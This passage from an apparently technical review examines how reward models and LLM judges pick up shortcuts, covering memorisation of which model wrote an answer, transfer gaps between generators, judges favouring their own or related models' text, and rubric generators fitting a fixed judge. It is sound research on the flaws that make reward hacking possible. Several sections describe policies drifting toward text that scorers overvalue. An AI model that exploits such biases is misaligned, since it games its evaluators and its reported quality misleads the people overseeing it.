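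Each of their 25 training subsets left out about a fifth of the users and everything they had rated. A held-out pair therefore came from a user whose ratings were not in the training data, but its answers came from the same generators as the training pairs. The reward models were built on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, and training adjusted the equivalent of about 2% of its parameters. The researchers deliberately trained for three passes over the data because they wanted to study memorisation, although accuracy on held-out pairs peaked after one (65% on PRISM, against 63% after three). Their reward models therefore probably memorised more than one trained for the usual single pass would.

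In PRISM, about 1,400 people held conversations with language models. On the first turn, each person saw up to four answers from the pool of 21 models and rated them from 1 to 100. The model with the highest-rated answer then wrote both answers on every later turn. The second dataset, COMMUNITY, has the same general structure, but users picked the best of four answers instead of rating them. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all the answers, so a reward model trained on COMMUNITY can't gain anything by telling generators apart.

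The researchers described each answer by 84 features, such as its length, its emotional tone and whether it complied with the request. They added the datasets' records, including the name of the model that wrote each answer. The reward models never received these names, so they could infer the author only from the text. The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict the memorisation measures from the differences between the two answers. On PRISM, it explained 56% of the variance in training memorisation, 52% in test generalisation and 39% in the difference between them.

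### The author as a predictor

To see which features mattered, Verhoeven and colleagues used SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from the individual inputs. The table shows the average size of the contributions from the four strongest feature groups on PRISM. The numbers are useful only for comparison with each other.

| Feature group | Pair in training | Pair held out | Difference (CM) |
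|---|---|---|---|
| Which models wrote the answers | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Gap between the user's two ratings | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The identity of the models that wrote the answers ranked first in every column. Its effect on held-out pairs is the most informative, because it means that the reward models applied what they had learned about those models to new users and new answers. When the user had rejected an answer from a better-liked model, the reward models were moderately less likely to give a correct verdict on pairs from training and much less likely to do so on held-out pairs. The drop on held-out pairs was largest for the least-liked models. The reward models seem to have learned which models usually win and then memorised the exceptions in the training data.

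Reward models would memorise exceptions in particular because the size of each training update depends on the factor $g$ from the previous section, which is large when the reward model gets a pair wrong. If a favoured author's answer scores two points higher than the alternative, $g$ is 0.88 when the user rejected that answer and 0.12 when the user chose it. The exception changes the reward model about seven times as much, and it does so again on each pass until the reward model gets the pair right.

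To check whether the result depended on model size, the researchers repeated the analysis with a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, using ten subsets instead of 25. The estimates for individual pairs correlated strongly with the earlier ones, and the same feature groups ranked highest. They caution that this doesn't show whether the result holds for models above 10 billion parameters.

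One reason to be careful with the ranking in the table is that the names also reveal whether both answers came from the same model, as they did on every turn after the first. These later turns made up about 19,000 of PRISM's 27,000 turns and had one pair each, so they could account for as much as a third of its 58,000 pairs. The reward models did noticeably worse on same-model pairs, especially in training, perhaps because two answers from one model are often about equally good. Some of the importance of identity may therefore come from separating these harder pairs from the rest.

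The ranking of features also depends on the statistic. By itself, model identity explained 27% of the variance in training memorisation, 12% in test generalisation and 2% in counterfactual memorisation, while the gap between the user's ratings explained 36%, 30% and 21%, respectively. Identity seems to matter mainly in combination with other features. However, the rating gap had an advantage because the training loss on PRISM used it directly.

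In COMMUNITY, a single generator wrote all the responses, which removed differences between generators as an artifact of the data collection, but the reward models still picked up another artifact. They did much worse on held-out pairs from users with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second recruitment wave. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or in the topics they discussed.

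### When the author is honest evidence

Some language models write better answers than others, so a reward model that scores their answers higher may be correct. In PRISM, the reward models' average scores ranked the 21 language models much as the users' ratings did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85.

Suppose people prefer model A's answer to model B's 70% of the time. A scorer that could tell which model wrote each answer but couldn't judge the answers themselves would do best to score A's answers 0.85 points higher than B's, since $\sigma(0.85)$ is 0.70. It would be right on 70% of pairs, and all its mistakes would be on pairs that B won. So when a scorer's mistakes are concentrated on pairs that the better-liked model lost, as they were on PRISM, the scorer may simply be making sensible use of how often that model wins.

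If raters don't know which model wrote which answer, the model's identity can affect their choice only through the text. A scorer that judged the text as well as the raters did would not predict their choices any better if it were also given the model's identity. The model's track record helps only because real scorers miss things that raters notice, such as a factual error. Relying on that record is still a shortcut in the sense defined earlier.

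A scorer's preference for an author is justified only to the extent that human preferences support it. In the example, a two-point lead for A would be too large, because it implies that people prefer A 88% of the time. Even a lead of the right size becomes misleading when style no longer indicates quality. A weaker model fine-tuned on A's answers could copy A's headings and tone without its accuracy, and the scorer would still favour its answers as if A had written them.

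The PRISM results hint that the reward models favoured some generators by more than their answers merited. Verhoeven and colleagues ranked the 21 generators twice, once by the average score of their chosen answers and once by that of their rejected answers. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 using the users' scores and 0.80 using the reward models' scores. The reward models thus treated each generator more uniformly than people did, which we would expect if they gave a fixed bonus for authorship. But individual users' ratings are noisy, and noise alone would lower the first correlation.

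The memorised exceptions also have more than one possible explanation. If the better-liked models had lost because of common, visible faults, a reward model could have learned to spot those faults in other pairs. It often failed to do so. The author cue may have interfered with learning about quality, or the users may have had personal reasons that no scorer could have found in the text. Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations and don't claim to have found causes.

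### Comparing reward models with human win rates

An outside measure of how good each author is can help here. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, took theirs from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, which imply how often people should prefer model $a$ to model $b$:

$$P(a) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\mathrm{Elo}_b - \mathrm{Elo}_a)/400}}$$

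A lead of 100 rating points corresponds to a win rate of 64%. Zhu and colleagues compared this with $\hat{P}(a)$, the average probability that a reward model gave to $a$'s answer over $b$'s, and defined the *mismatch degree* as

$$\mathrm{MD} = \left| \frac{\hat{P}(a) - P(a)}{\max\big(P(a),\, 1 - P(a)\big)} \right|$$

They scored answers to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, with five public reward models. The scores generally rose with the Elo ratings, but some models scored far higher than their ratings justified. The most extreme was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a 9-billion-parameter model given extra training on preferences. Compared with GPT-4o-mini, it had mismatch degrees of 0.51 to 0.64 with four of the reward models and 0.16 with the fifth. If people preferred it to GPT-4o-mini 40% of the time, a mismatch degree of 0.64 would mean that the reward model scored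 it higher 78% of the time. At that mismatch degree, the reward model's win rate is at least 32 points above the true win rate, whatever the true rate is, because the denominator in the mismatch formula is never below one half.

Arena voters' preferences don't justify an excess that large, but the reward model might have been rewarding real merits that the voters missed. To reduce the excess, Zhu and colleagues subtracted a constant from the scores of the over-scored model's answers so that its win rate matched the Elo prediction, relabelled the pairs accordingly and trained the reward model further on them. The reward model with the largest mismatch then improved from 68.7% to 73.9% on the chat portion of RM-Bench, which tests subtle differences in content across several writing styles. The same training without the correction produced 68.9%. This suggests that much of the excess was a mistake,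 at least for that reward model. The other four reward models gained between 0.2 and 2.6 points.

The corrected labels also show how closely an answer's style tracked the model that wrote it. Before the correction, emojis appeared 2.38 times as often in the answers the reward model preferred as in those it rejected. The correction used only the name of the model that wrote each answer, yet it lowered the ratio to 0.61.

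It is less clear that the reward models were recognising a particular generator. When Zhu and colleagues scored all 228 models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, many small models trained on preferences ranked at the top, above much stronger commercial systems. They conclude that the reward models favour a class of models and suggest that shared datasets or training methods are responsible. Overoptimisation is a plausible explanation, because preference training pushes a model towards whatever earns high scores, and these models may all have learned the habits that reward models overvalue. A reward model could then over-score them without having learned anything specific to their answers.

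A mismatch of zero wouldn't rule out a shortcut either. The scorer in the earlier example, which gives A a fixed lead of 0.85 and ignores the text, has a mismatch of zero because it favours A as often as people do. Comparing win rates can reveal an excessive preference for an author, but not how a scorer with the right average produces its scores.

### How typical an answer is of one model

Another approach doesn't need to know who wrote the answer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, asked whether reward models give higher scores to text that a particular language model would be likely to write. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and the log of this probability, divided by the text's length in bytes, shows how natural the text is to that model. Some sentences are natural to every model, so the researchers subtracted the median for the others:

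$$s_m(x, y) = \frac{\ln P_m(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{bytes}(y)}, \qquad \Delta s_m(x, y) = s_m(x, y) - \operatorname*{median}_{p \neq m} \, s_p(x, y)$$

If $\Delta s_m$ is positive, the answer is more typical of model $m$ than of the other models. The *model-style sensitivity* is the rank correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and the reward. A positive sensitivity means that answers typical of $m$ tend to score higher, and a negative one means the opposite.

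Fein and colleagues used ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and tested five reward models, several of them among the best available. They took 2,400 prompts from real users, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, from a dataset with answers by 24 models. The correlation between style and reward rank averaged 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value for each reward model, and reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for individual language models. Squaring these correlations gives a rough estimate of the variance in reward ranks that style accounts for, about 1% on average and 4% to 16% for individual language models. The correlations remained statistically significant when the researchers changed the set of language models or the way they adjusted for length.

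These effects are small, and they may reflect quality as well as style. If Qwen models write better answers than Llama models, text typical of Qwen deserves higher scores, but the measure includes no human rating or answer key to show how much higher.

The correlation also pools answers to different prompts. A Bradley-Terry reward model learns only from score differences within a prompt, so its scores for different prompts are not strictly comparable. If a reward model gives high scores to all mathematics answers, and mathematical text is especially natural to Qwen, the pooled correlation will be positive even if it has no preference between two answers to the same problem. Fein and colleagues raise a similar objection to corrections for length bias, noting that an improvement across pooled prompts may not carry over to choosing among answers to one prompt. They had two answers to each prompt,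 so they could have compared answers within prompts.

### Rewording the answers

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models depend on the wording of the model that wrote the answers. The benchmark has 2,830 pairs. Gemini-3-Flash wrote both answers in each pair, one to meet a particular user's needs and the other to miss them while still being a good general answer. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct then reworded all the answers without changing their meaning. Across six reward models, accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +0.8 percentage points, within the margin of error of about 3 points.

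This is evidence that the reward models' success on this benchmark didn't depend on exact wording. It is little evidence of whether they recognise generators, because the same model wrote both answers in every pair and another model rewrote them both, so the author's identity could never have revealed which answer was better. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual verdicts change, if as many pairs go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

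There are reasons to doubt even the narrower conclusion that style played no part. Simple classifiers that used only style, such as the frequency of common function words or the average sentence length, picked the chosen answer 61% to 65% of the time. The six reward models averaged 60% to 68% on the original answers in the same analysis. The classifiers had an advantage because they were trained on the benchmark's own pairs, but their results show that style carried information about the label, and some of that information may have remained after the rewording. It is also puzzling that the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model starts at 62.0% in the rewording test but averages 68.5% in the main table. That gap is three times as large as the biggest change from rewording.

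Razin and colleagues' paraphrasing experiment, described in the previous section, suggests the opposite. Their ordinary reward models lost almost 9 points of accuracy on reworded or translated answers from UltraFeedback, which does mix many generators. Rewriting such answers removes differences between generators, so we would expect accuracy to fall if the reward models had been using those differences. But rewriting can also blur real differences in quality, and translation changes far more than style, so the contrast between the two experiments is only suggestive.

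A stronger test would be to edit particular stylistic features out of the answers and confirm that the meaning stayed the same. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) did this for text classifiers trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Ravuru and Srivastava found ten surface features that predicted the labels, then had a language model edit them out of the examples. When an example had several of these features, the language model tried to remove them together, which makes the effect of each one less certain. By this test, the BERT classifier relied on nine of the features and the RoBERTa classifier on six, though both were trained on the same data. A correlation in the data therefore doesn't show which features a given model uses. Ravuru and Srivastava also searched a reward-model benchmark for features that predict its labels, but they didn't test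 whether any reward model relied on them.

The equivalent experiment for generators would be to rewrite A's answers in B's style and B's answers in A's, and have people check that the content hadn't changed. If the scores didn't change either, the preference for A would be based on the content of its answers. Any change in score due to the style would directly measure the shortcut.

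## How well do scorers judge generators they were not trained on?

Developers often train a judge on answers from current models and, months later, use it to compare answers from newer ones. Singh and colleagues simulated this by training judges on answers from older, weaker generators and testing them on answers from newer, stronger ones. They also tested the reverse. On the stronger generators' answers to mathematics problems, judges trained on the weaker generators scored about 4 percentage points lower than judges trained on the stronger ones.

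### Sorting the generators and training the judges

To measure the strength of the generators, Singh and colleagues had nine open models answer each question 20 times and counted how often they were right. On DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, the models fell into two groups:

- The weak group (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B) got 17% to 26% right.
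- The strong group (Gemma-3-12B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small-24B) got 42% to 50% right.

The same two groups appeared on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law and psychology.

Each judge was trained on answers from three generators in one group. These never included the judge's own base model, because language models can favour their own answers and often struggle to tell which of them are right. Every training pair consisted of one right and one wrong answer from the same generator, labelled using the answer key. The weak and strong training sets covered the same questions, and each had 70,000 pairs for DeepScaleR and 10,000 for MMLU-Pro.

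The judges started from Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B or Mistral-24B (only the last two for MMLU-Pro). GPT-4o, the teacher, wrote several explanations for each pair, some ending in the right verdict and some in the wrong one. The judges were trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to imitate the correct explanations, with DPO to prefer correct explanations to incorrect ones, or with both.

A judge got credit for a test pair only if it picked the right answer in both orders of presentation. Random guessing therefore scores 25% on average, and always picking the first answer scores zero.

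### Four ways to compare the judges

The table below averages the DeepScaleR results over the nine combinations of base model and recipe. The test questions were all new to the judges.

| Judge | Weak generators' answers | Strong generators' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model without judge training | 35.1% | 31.6% |
| Trained on weak generators | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained on strong generators | 53.4% | 55.0% |

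Singh and colleagues compare the four results for trained judges in four ways. FutureProof, as in the first section, is the whole change when a judge trained on weak generators moves to strong answers:

$$\mathrm{FutureProof} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

It averages −3.6 points. RefreshAdvantage is the transfer gap from weak to strong generators:

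$$\mathrm{RefreshAdvantage} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

It averages 4.1 points. BackCompatibility is the change in accuracy on weak answers when the newer judge replaces the older one:

$$\mathrm{BackCompatibility} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

It averages −1.1, so the transfer gap from strong to weak generators is only 1.1 points. CompatibilityShift compares the newer judge's accuracy on weak answers with its accuracy on strong ones:

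$$\mathrm{CompatibilityShift} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}})$$

It averages −1.6, although weak answers are the easier ones for a model without judge training. The individual judges varied a good deal:

| Base model and recipe | FutureProof | Refresh-Advantage | Back-Compatibility | Compatibility-Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | −4.1 | +0.3 | −1.9 | +1.9 |
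| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT+DPO | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −1.3 |
| Ministral-8B, DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT+DPO | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −2.0 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −3.4 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT+DPO | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −2.6 |

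With 2,500 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point, and the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of at most about 1.4 points. The RefreshAdvantage of the SFT judges could therefore be due to chance, but the gains of 4 points or more with the other two recipes are unlikely to be. Retraining the same judge could also change the result somewhat.

Judge size shows no clear effect on the gain from fresh data on DeepScaleR. Singh and colleagues write that larger judges gain more when DPO is part of the recipe, citing a 7.6-point gain for Mistral-24B under DPO. However, their results table lists that gain as 4.4 points, and the 7.6 is for Ministral-8B trained with both SFT and DPO. On MMLU-Pro, Mistral-24B gained about 1 point more than Ministral-8B with every recipe.

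The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro. FutureProof averaged −0.9, RefreshAdvantage +2.7, BackCompatibility +0.7 and CompatibilityShift −1.0. Singh and colleagues suggest that changing the generator matters less for knowledge questions than for long mathematical reasoning.

### How much of this is overfitting?

The base models scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the strong answers in DeepScaleR, even though they had no judge training and so no training generators to overfit to. The judges trained on weak generators dropped by about the same amount, so FutureProof alone is not evidence of overfitting.

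The judges trained on weak generators improved almost equally on both kinds of answer, gaining 19.4 points over their base models on weak answers and 19.3 on strong ones. Judges trained on strong generators gained 23.3 points on strong answers and 18.3 on weak ones. A judge trained on older models was therefore still far better at judging newer ones than an untrained judge, but it gained about 4 points less than a judge trained on the newer models' answers.

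Dividing the whole drop as in the first section gives

$$\underbrace{54.5 - 50.9}_{\text{whole drop: } 3.6} \;=\; \underbrace{54.5 - 55.0}_{\text{harder answers: } -0.5} \;+\; \underbrace{55.0 - 50.9}_{\text{transfer gap: } 4.1}$$

The part due to harder answers is slightly negative, because judges trained on the strong generators did as well on those generators' answers as the other judges did on weak generators' answers. So the strong generators' answers were harder only for judges that had not trained on them.

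Part of the transfer gap may arise because strong generators' answers are better training material for judging any generator, not because the judge is matched to its generator. The MMLU-Pro results are consistent with this, since judges trained on strong answers did slightly better than those trained on weak answers even when judging weak answers. Averaging the transfer gaps in the two directions removes any such general advantage. The average is 2.6 points on DeepScaleR and 1.0 on MMLU-Pro, and it is positive for all 15 combinations of dataset, base model and recipe, so these judges did fit their generators, but only modestly.

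### What the judges may have learned

Since both answers in a pair came from the same generator, the gap can't come from the judge recognising which generator wrote them. The gap may arise because the generators make different mistakes. A weak model might make arithmetic errors, while a strong one might misread a condition in the problem and then carry out every step correctly. A judge that had learned to check the arithmetic would miss the misreading.

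Style could still play a part, because a generator can write differently when it is wrong. If one model's wrong solutions tend to run long or change direction halfway, a judge can learn to penalize those traits, which may not indicate errors in another model's answers. The same-generator rule removes style differences between generators, but not those between one generator's good and bad answers. Singh and colleagues instructed the judges to ignore style and length, but a prompt can't prevent a judge from learning such a pattern in training.

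The choice of questions adds another difference. A generator could supply pairs only for questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Singh and colleagues found that these made up 36% to 65% of the DeepScaleR problems, depending on the generator. When a question meets this condition for both a weak and a strong model, the weak model will usually fail and the strong one will usually succeed. More of the weak model's right answers may therefore come from faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct result. Because the answer key covers only the result, a judge trained on weak generators may have learned from more solutions that were labeled right but contain mistakes.

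The gap was also wider on questions from the training set, even with newly sampled answers. The average RefreshAdvantage on DeepScaleR rose from 4.1 to 6.2 points. Memorising each problem's correct result wouldn't explain this, because it would help on any generator's answers. Perhaps the judges also remembered the wrong answers that their generators tended to give to particular problems. This would matter in reinforcement learning if the policy trains on the same prompts as its reward model.

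Each judge learned from a mixture of three generators, so the experiment can't measure the transfer gap between two particular generators. The groups also share families, with Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 in one and their successors in the other, so the gap might be larger for an unrelated family. The groups differ in both age and strength, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The newest generator dates from March 2025, and the gap could be quite different for the much stronger models released since then.

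### Training on old answers and then on new ones

Retraining a judge from scratch for every new generation of models is expensive. It is cheaper to train the old judge further on new answers. Singh and colleagues tested this approach on DeepScaleR with DPO. They took the judges already trained for three passes over the weak generators' answers and trained them for one more pass, this time over the strong generators' answers.

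| Base model | Tested on | Weak only | Weak, then strong | Strong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | weak answers | 39.4% | 40.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | strong answers | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | weak answers | 56.4% | 55.3% | 57.2% |
| Ministral-8B | strong answers | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | weak answers | 68.6% | 66.8% | 66.3% |
| Mistral-24B | strong answers | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

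The extra pass improved Llama-3.1-8B on strong answers by 3.3 points but had almost no effect on the other two. All three remained about 4 points behind the judges trained only on strong answers.

Judges retrained from scratch still lead those updated by continued training by 3.7, 4.3 and 3.7 points, according to the formula for RefreshAdvantage. Singh and colleagues infer instead that continued training largely removes the benefit of retraining from scratch, because their chart shows RefreshAdvantage shrinking to 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points. Those figures are the amounts by which the updated judges beat the old ones.

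FutureProof moved closer to zero for all three judges. For Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, this was mostly because the extra pass made them worse at judging weak answers, which narrowed the difference without making them better at judging strong ones.

These results come from DPO with $\beta = 1.0$, which keeps the judge close to its starting point. With the looser setting used for the other DPO judges ($\beta = 0.1$), Llama-3.1-8B improved by 4.5 points on strong answers, but Ministral-8B fell by 1.7 and Mistral-24B by 3.0. On questions from the training set, all three improved under both settings. The second stage may therefore have taught the two Mistral judges more about particular questions than about the new generators. A longer second stage, or one with new questions, might work better.

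### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of an answer, so its scores depend on how the generator divides its reasoning as well as on the mistakes the generator makes. In *HumblePRM*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) used such a model to score policies that had not generated any of its training data. These policies answer questions about images, and the aim was to make them decline when an image is too ambiguous to support safe advice.

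The scorer started from Qwen 3.5 0.8B and was trained on 3,000 answers written by small GPT, Gemini and Claude models. Each answer had three marked steps: a description of the image, a judgement of whether that description was enough to base a response on, and the response itself. In half of the answers, the model writing the answer had deliberately spoiled either the description or the judgement. The scorer learned to label each step right or wrong. For comparison, an otherwise identical scorer learned only from the label on the final response.

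Reddy and colleagues then used both scorers to train two policies by reinforcement learning, one from the scorer's family (Qwen 3.5 2B) and one from another (Gemma 4 E4B). The table shows how often each policy declined to answer and gave ambiguity as its reason, across 931 ambiguous questions.

| Policy | Before training | Scorer of final responses | Scorer of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 48.7% | 48.3% | 61.6% |
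| Gemma 4 E4B | 59.0% | 55.4% | 63.6% |

The step scorer helped both policies, beating the scorer of final responses by 13.2 points for Qwen and 8.2 for Gemma. On a separate test with clear images, the two scorers did about equally well. Under a second grading scheme, which sorted responses into different categories, the share of ambiguous questions that the policy declined to answer rose from 22% to 91% for Qwen and from 12% to 39% for Gemma.

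The smaller improvement for Gemma could be a transfer gap, but could also reflect Gemma's larger size and different starting point. Separating these explanations would have required a Gemma-based scorer trained on the same 3,000 answers, and the step scorer's accuracy on each policy's own steps, which benchmark results measure only indirectly. The experimenters did not repeat the runs with different random seeds, so the variation between runs is unknown.

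Training also made the policies' answers more like those the scorer was trained on. Before reinforcement learning, each policy learned the three-step format by imitating 1,000 answers from the scorer's training set. During reinforcement learning, any answer that broke the format received a reward of zero. The Gemma policy was therefore already writing in much the same form as the scorer's training generators when the scorer began to judge it. Such fine-tuning may be a practical way to reduce a mismatch, but it makes the result weak evidence that step scorers can judge an unfamiliar generator as it normally writes.

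### Policy training with a mismatched reward model

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) tests whether a reward model's score on the benchmark predicts how well the model trains a policy. Most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts have one correct answer and three incorrect ones, and the answers come from a wide range of models.

The study used 17 reward models in separate runs of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Every run started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model as it was before preference training, when it averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The reward models differed in base model and training data. One dataset was Tülu 3's own preference mixture of 270,000 pairs, whose prompts were also used for PPO. The other was Skywork, a separate collection of 80,000 pairs.

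As a second check, Malik and colleagues took prompts from a partly different set of benchmarks, sampled 16 answers to each from the same starting policy, and used each reward model to pick the best one.

| Reward models | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu base, data including Tülu's mixture | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base, data including Tülu's mixture | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
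| Tülu base, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Tülu base, labels deliberately reversed | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The reward models based on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 answers. In PPO, however, they improved the policy by 0.4 to 2.3 points, while the nine matched reward models improved it by 5.4 to 6.6. One matched reward model scored only 49.8 on the benchmark, but the policy trained with it reached 60.2.

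The mismatch was small by some measures, since Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a pretrained model and differ only in their later training. Two of the matched reward models started from a later stage of Tülu than the policy did, and they worked as well as the other matched models. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy.

A transfer gap on the policy's original answers can't explain the poor PPO results, because the Llama-based reward models judged those answers most accurately. The problem must have arisen during training. The policy may have moved towards answers that these reward models misjudged. Alternatively, their scores may have had a different spread, which would change how strongly the reward counts against the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. The PPO results still lagged when the penalty was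 weaker, which makes the second explanation less likely, but testing one other setting can't rule it out.

Reward models also give slightly higher scores to the kind of text that their base model writes. Malik and colleagues had many reward models rank answers from eight generators to 977 prompts. Reward models built on the same base model ranked answers from that model, or its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. A Llama-based reward model might therefore have trained the policy to answer more like Llama without making it better at the tasks. Malik and colleagues did not test whether this caused the poor PPO results. The same bias could also make a scorer rate related generators too highly, so whether a scorer and its generator should be related at all is a separate question.

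The two Skywork runs are harder to interpret. Malik and colleagues attribute the lower results to training prompts that didn't match the prompts in PPO. But Tülu's mixture also contains answers generated by the starting policy, and leaving it out may have removed the only answers from that generator in the reward model's training data. The Skywork data also differed in size and labels. Any of these differences could explain why these runs scored 1 to 4 points lower than the matched ones.

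The RewardBench 2 results can be reconciled with those of Reddy and colleagues, whose Qwen-based scorer helped a Gemma policy. The mismatched reward models in RewardBench 2 also improved their policy a little, but matched ones improved it more. The Gemma experiment did not include a matched scorer, so it could not show whether one would have helped more. The tasks also differed, since Reddy and colleagues' scorer judged three steps in a fixed format, while the Tülu reward models judged open-ended answers of many kinds.

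Only five of the 17 PPO runs used a mismatched reward model, and all 17 trained the same policy. Malik and colleagues also used only reward models that share the policy's tokenizer, because combining two tokenizers in PPO is complicated. This excluded their Qwen-based reward models, so it is unknown how much a mismatch between model families hurts performance. They advise developers to use the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train one from their own policy's line of models, instead of downloading the high-scoring model itself.

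## What do reward models and rubrics take over from the judge they were trained with?

The transfer gaps so far have come from changing the model that writes the answers, but a scorer can also depend on its evaluator. A scorer trained on labels from a language model learns that model's preferences, including the mistaken ones. When a scorer writes rubrics for a judge to apply, training can fit the rubrics to what that judge interprets well.

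### Labels from a language model

Suppose an answer $y$ to prompt $x$ has a quality $q(x, y)$, measured on the same scale as a reward model's scores. The evaluator adds a bonus $b(x, y)$ for something irrelevant, such as the phrasing of its own model family. If the evaluator follows the Bradley-Terry rule with $q + b$ in place of the score, the reward model with the lowest average loss is

$$r^*(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(x, y) + c(x)$$

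where $c(x)$ is a constant for each prompt and has no effect on comparisons. With a bonus of one point, the favoured phrasing wins 73% of comparisons between equally good answers. Collecting more labels from the same evaluator only brings the reward model closer to $r^*$, bonus included.

Random mistakes by the evaluator do less harm than bias. Suppose an unbiased evaluator reverses one verdict in ten at random. An answer that should win 80% of its comparisons then wins 74%, and one that should win 50% still wins 50%. A reward model trained on these verdicts will understate the differences between answers but still rank the better one first.

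Some of a judge's biases become noise of this kind in the labels. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which studies rubrics for judging images, measured how much the order of two images affects a judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human preferences on 91.7% of pairs in the benchmark's original order, but on only 61.5% after the experimenters swapped the images. A reward model that scores each image separately can't learn this bias, because the order isn't part of its input. If developers randomise the order when they collect labels, the bias has the same effect as reversing some labels by accident. A reward model can learn a judge's preference for certain phrasing, though, because the phrasing is in the text it scores.

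Judges' preference for their own writing is the best-known bias of this second kind. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own summaries from other writers' more often than chance. When the researchers fine-tuned models to recognise their own text better, the models' preference for that text grew as their recognition improved.

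The preference can also extend to text that the judge didn't write. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied setups in which one model writes synthetic training data, a student model learns from it, and a judge compares the student with other models. The judge and the data writer count as related if they are the same model, one descends from the other, or both belong to the same family. They found that judges favoured students trained on data from related models.

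Those experiments tested judges that evaluate finished models. If the same judges labelled preference pairs, the advantage they give to related students would be part of $b$, and a reward model would learn it. Test labels from another judge from the same family could make the reward model look more accurate than it is.

### How a fixed judge shapes a rubric generator

A rubric generator can pick up a judge's peculiarities even if every label is correct. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, trained Qwen3-8B to write rubrics for a much smaller judge, Qwen3-1.7B, whose weights never changed. The rubric generator reads a question $q$ and writes several alternative rubrics without seeing any answers. For each rubric $r$, the judge scores a preferred answer $a^+$ and a worse answer $a^-$ from 0 to 1. The rubric then earns the reward

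$$R(r) = 0.7\,\big(J(q, r, a^+) - J(q, r, a^-)\big) + 0.3\,R_{\text{format}}(r)$$

where $J$ is the judge's score and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the rubric has a structure that the judge can parse and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning makes the rubrics with above-average rewards more likely. The preference pairs came from the policy's own answers at different stages of training, so they changed as the policy did, which is a matter for the next section.

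Suppose the judge gives the two answers 0.7 and 0.6 under one rubric, and 0.9 and 0.3 under another. If both rubrics are well formed, the first earns a reward of 0.37 and the second earns 0.72. The second rubric may describe quality better, or it may mean the same as the first but contain a phrase that this judge happens to apply more strictly. It earns the same reward either way, because no other judge takes part.

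Two features of the method limit how far the wording can drift into a private code. The rubric generator never sees the answers, so it can't tailor a rubric to a particular pair. A penalty also keeps its text close to what the original Qwen3-8B would write, though the penalty is light (coefficient 0.001).

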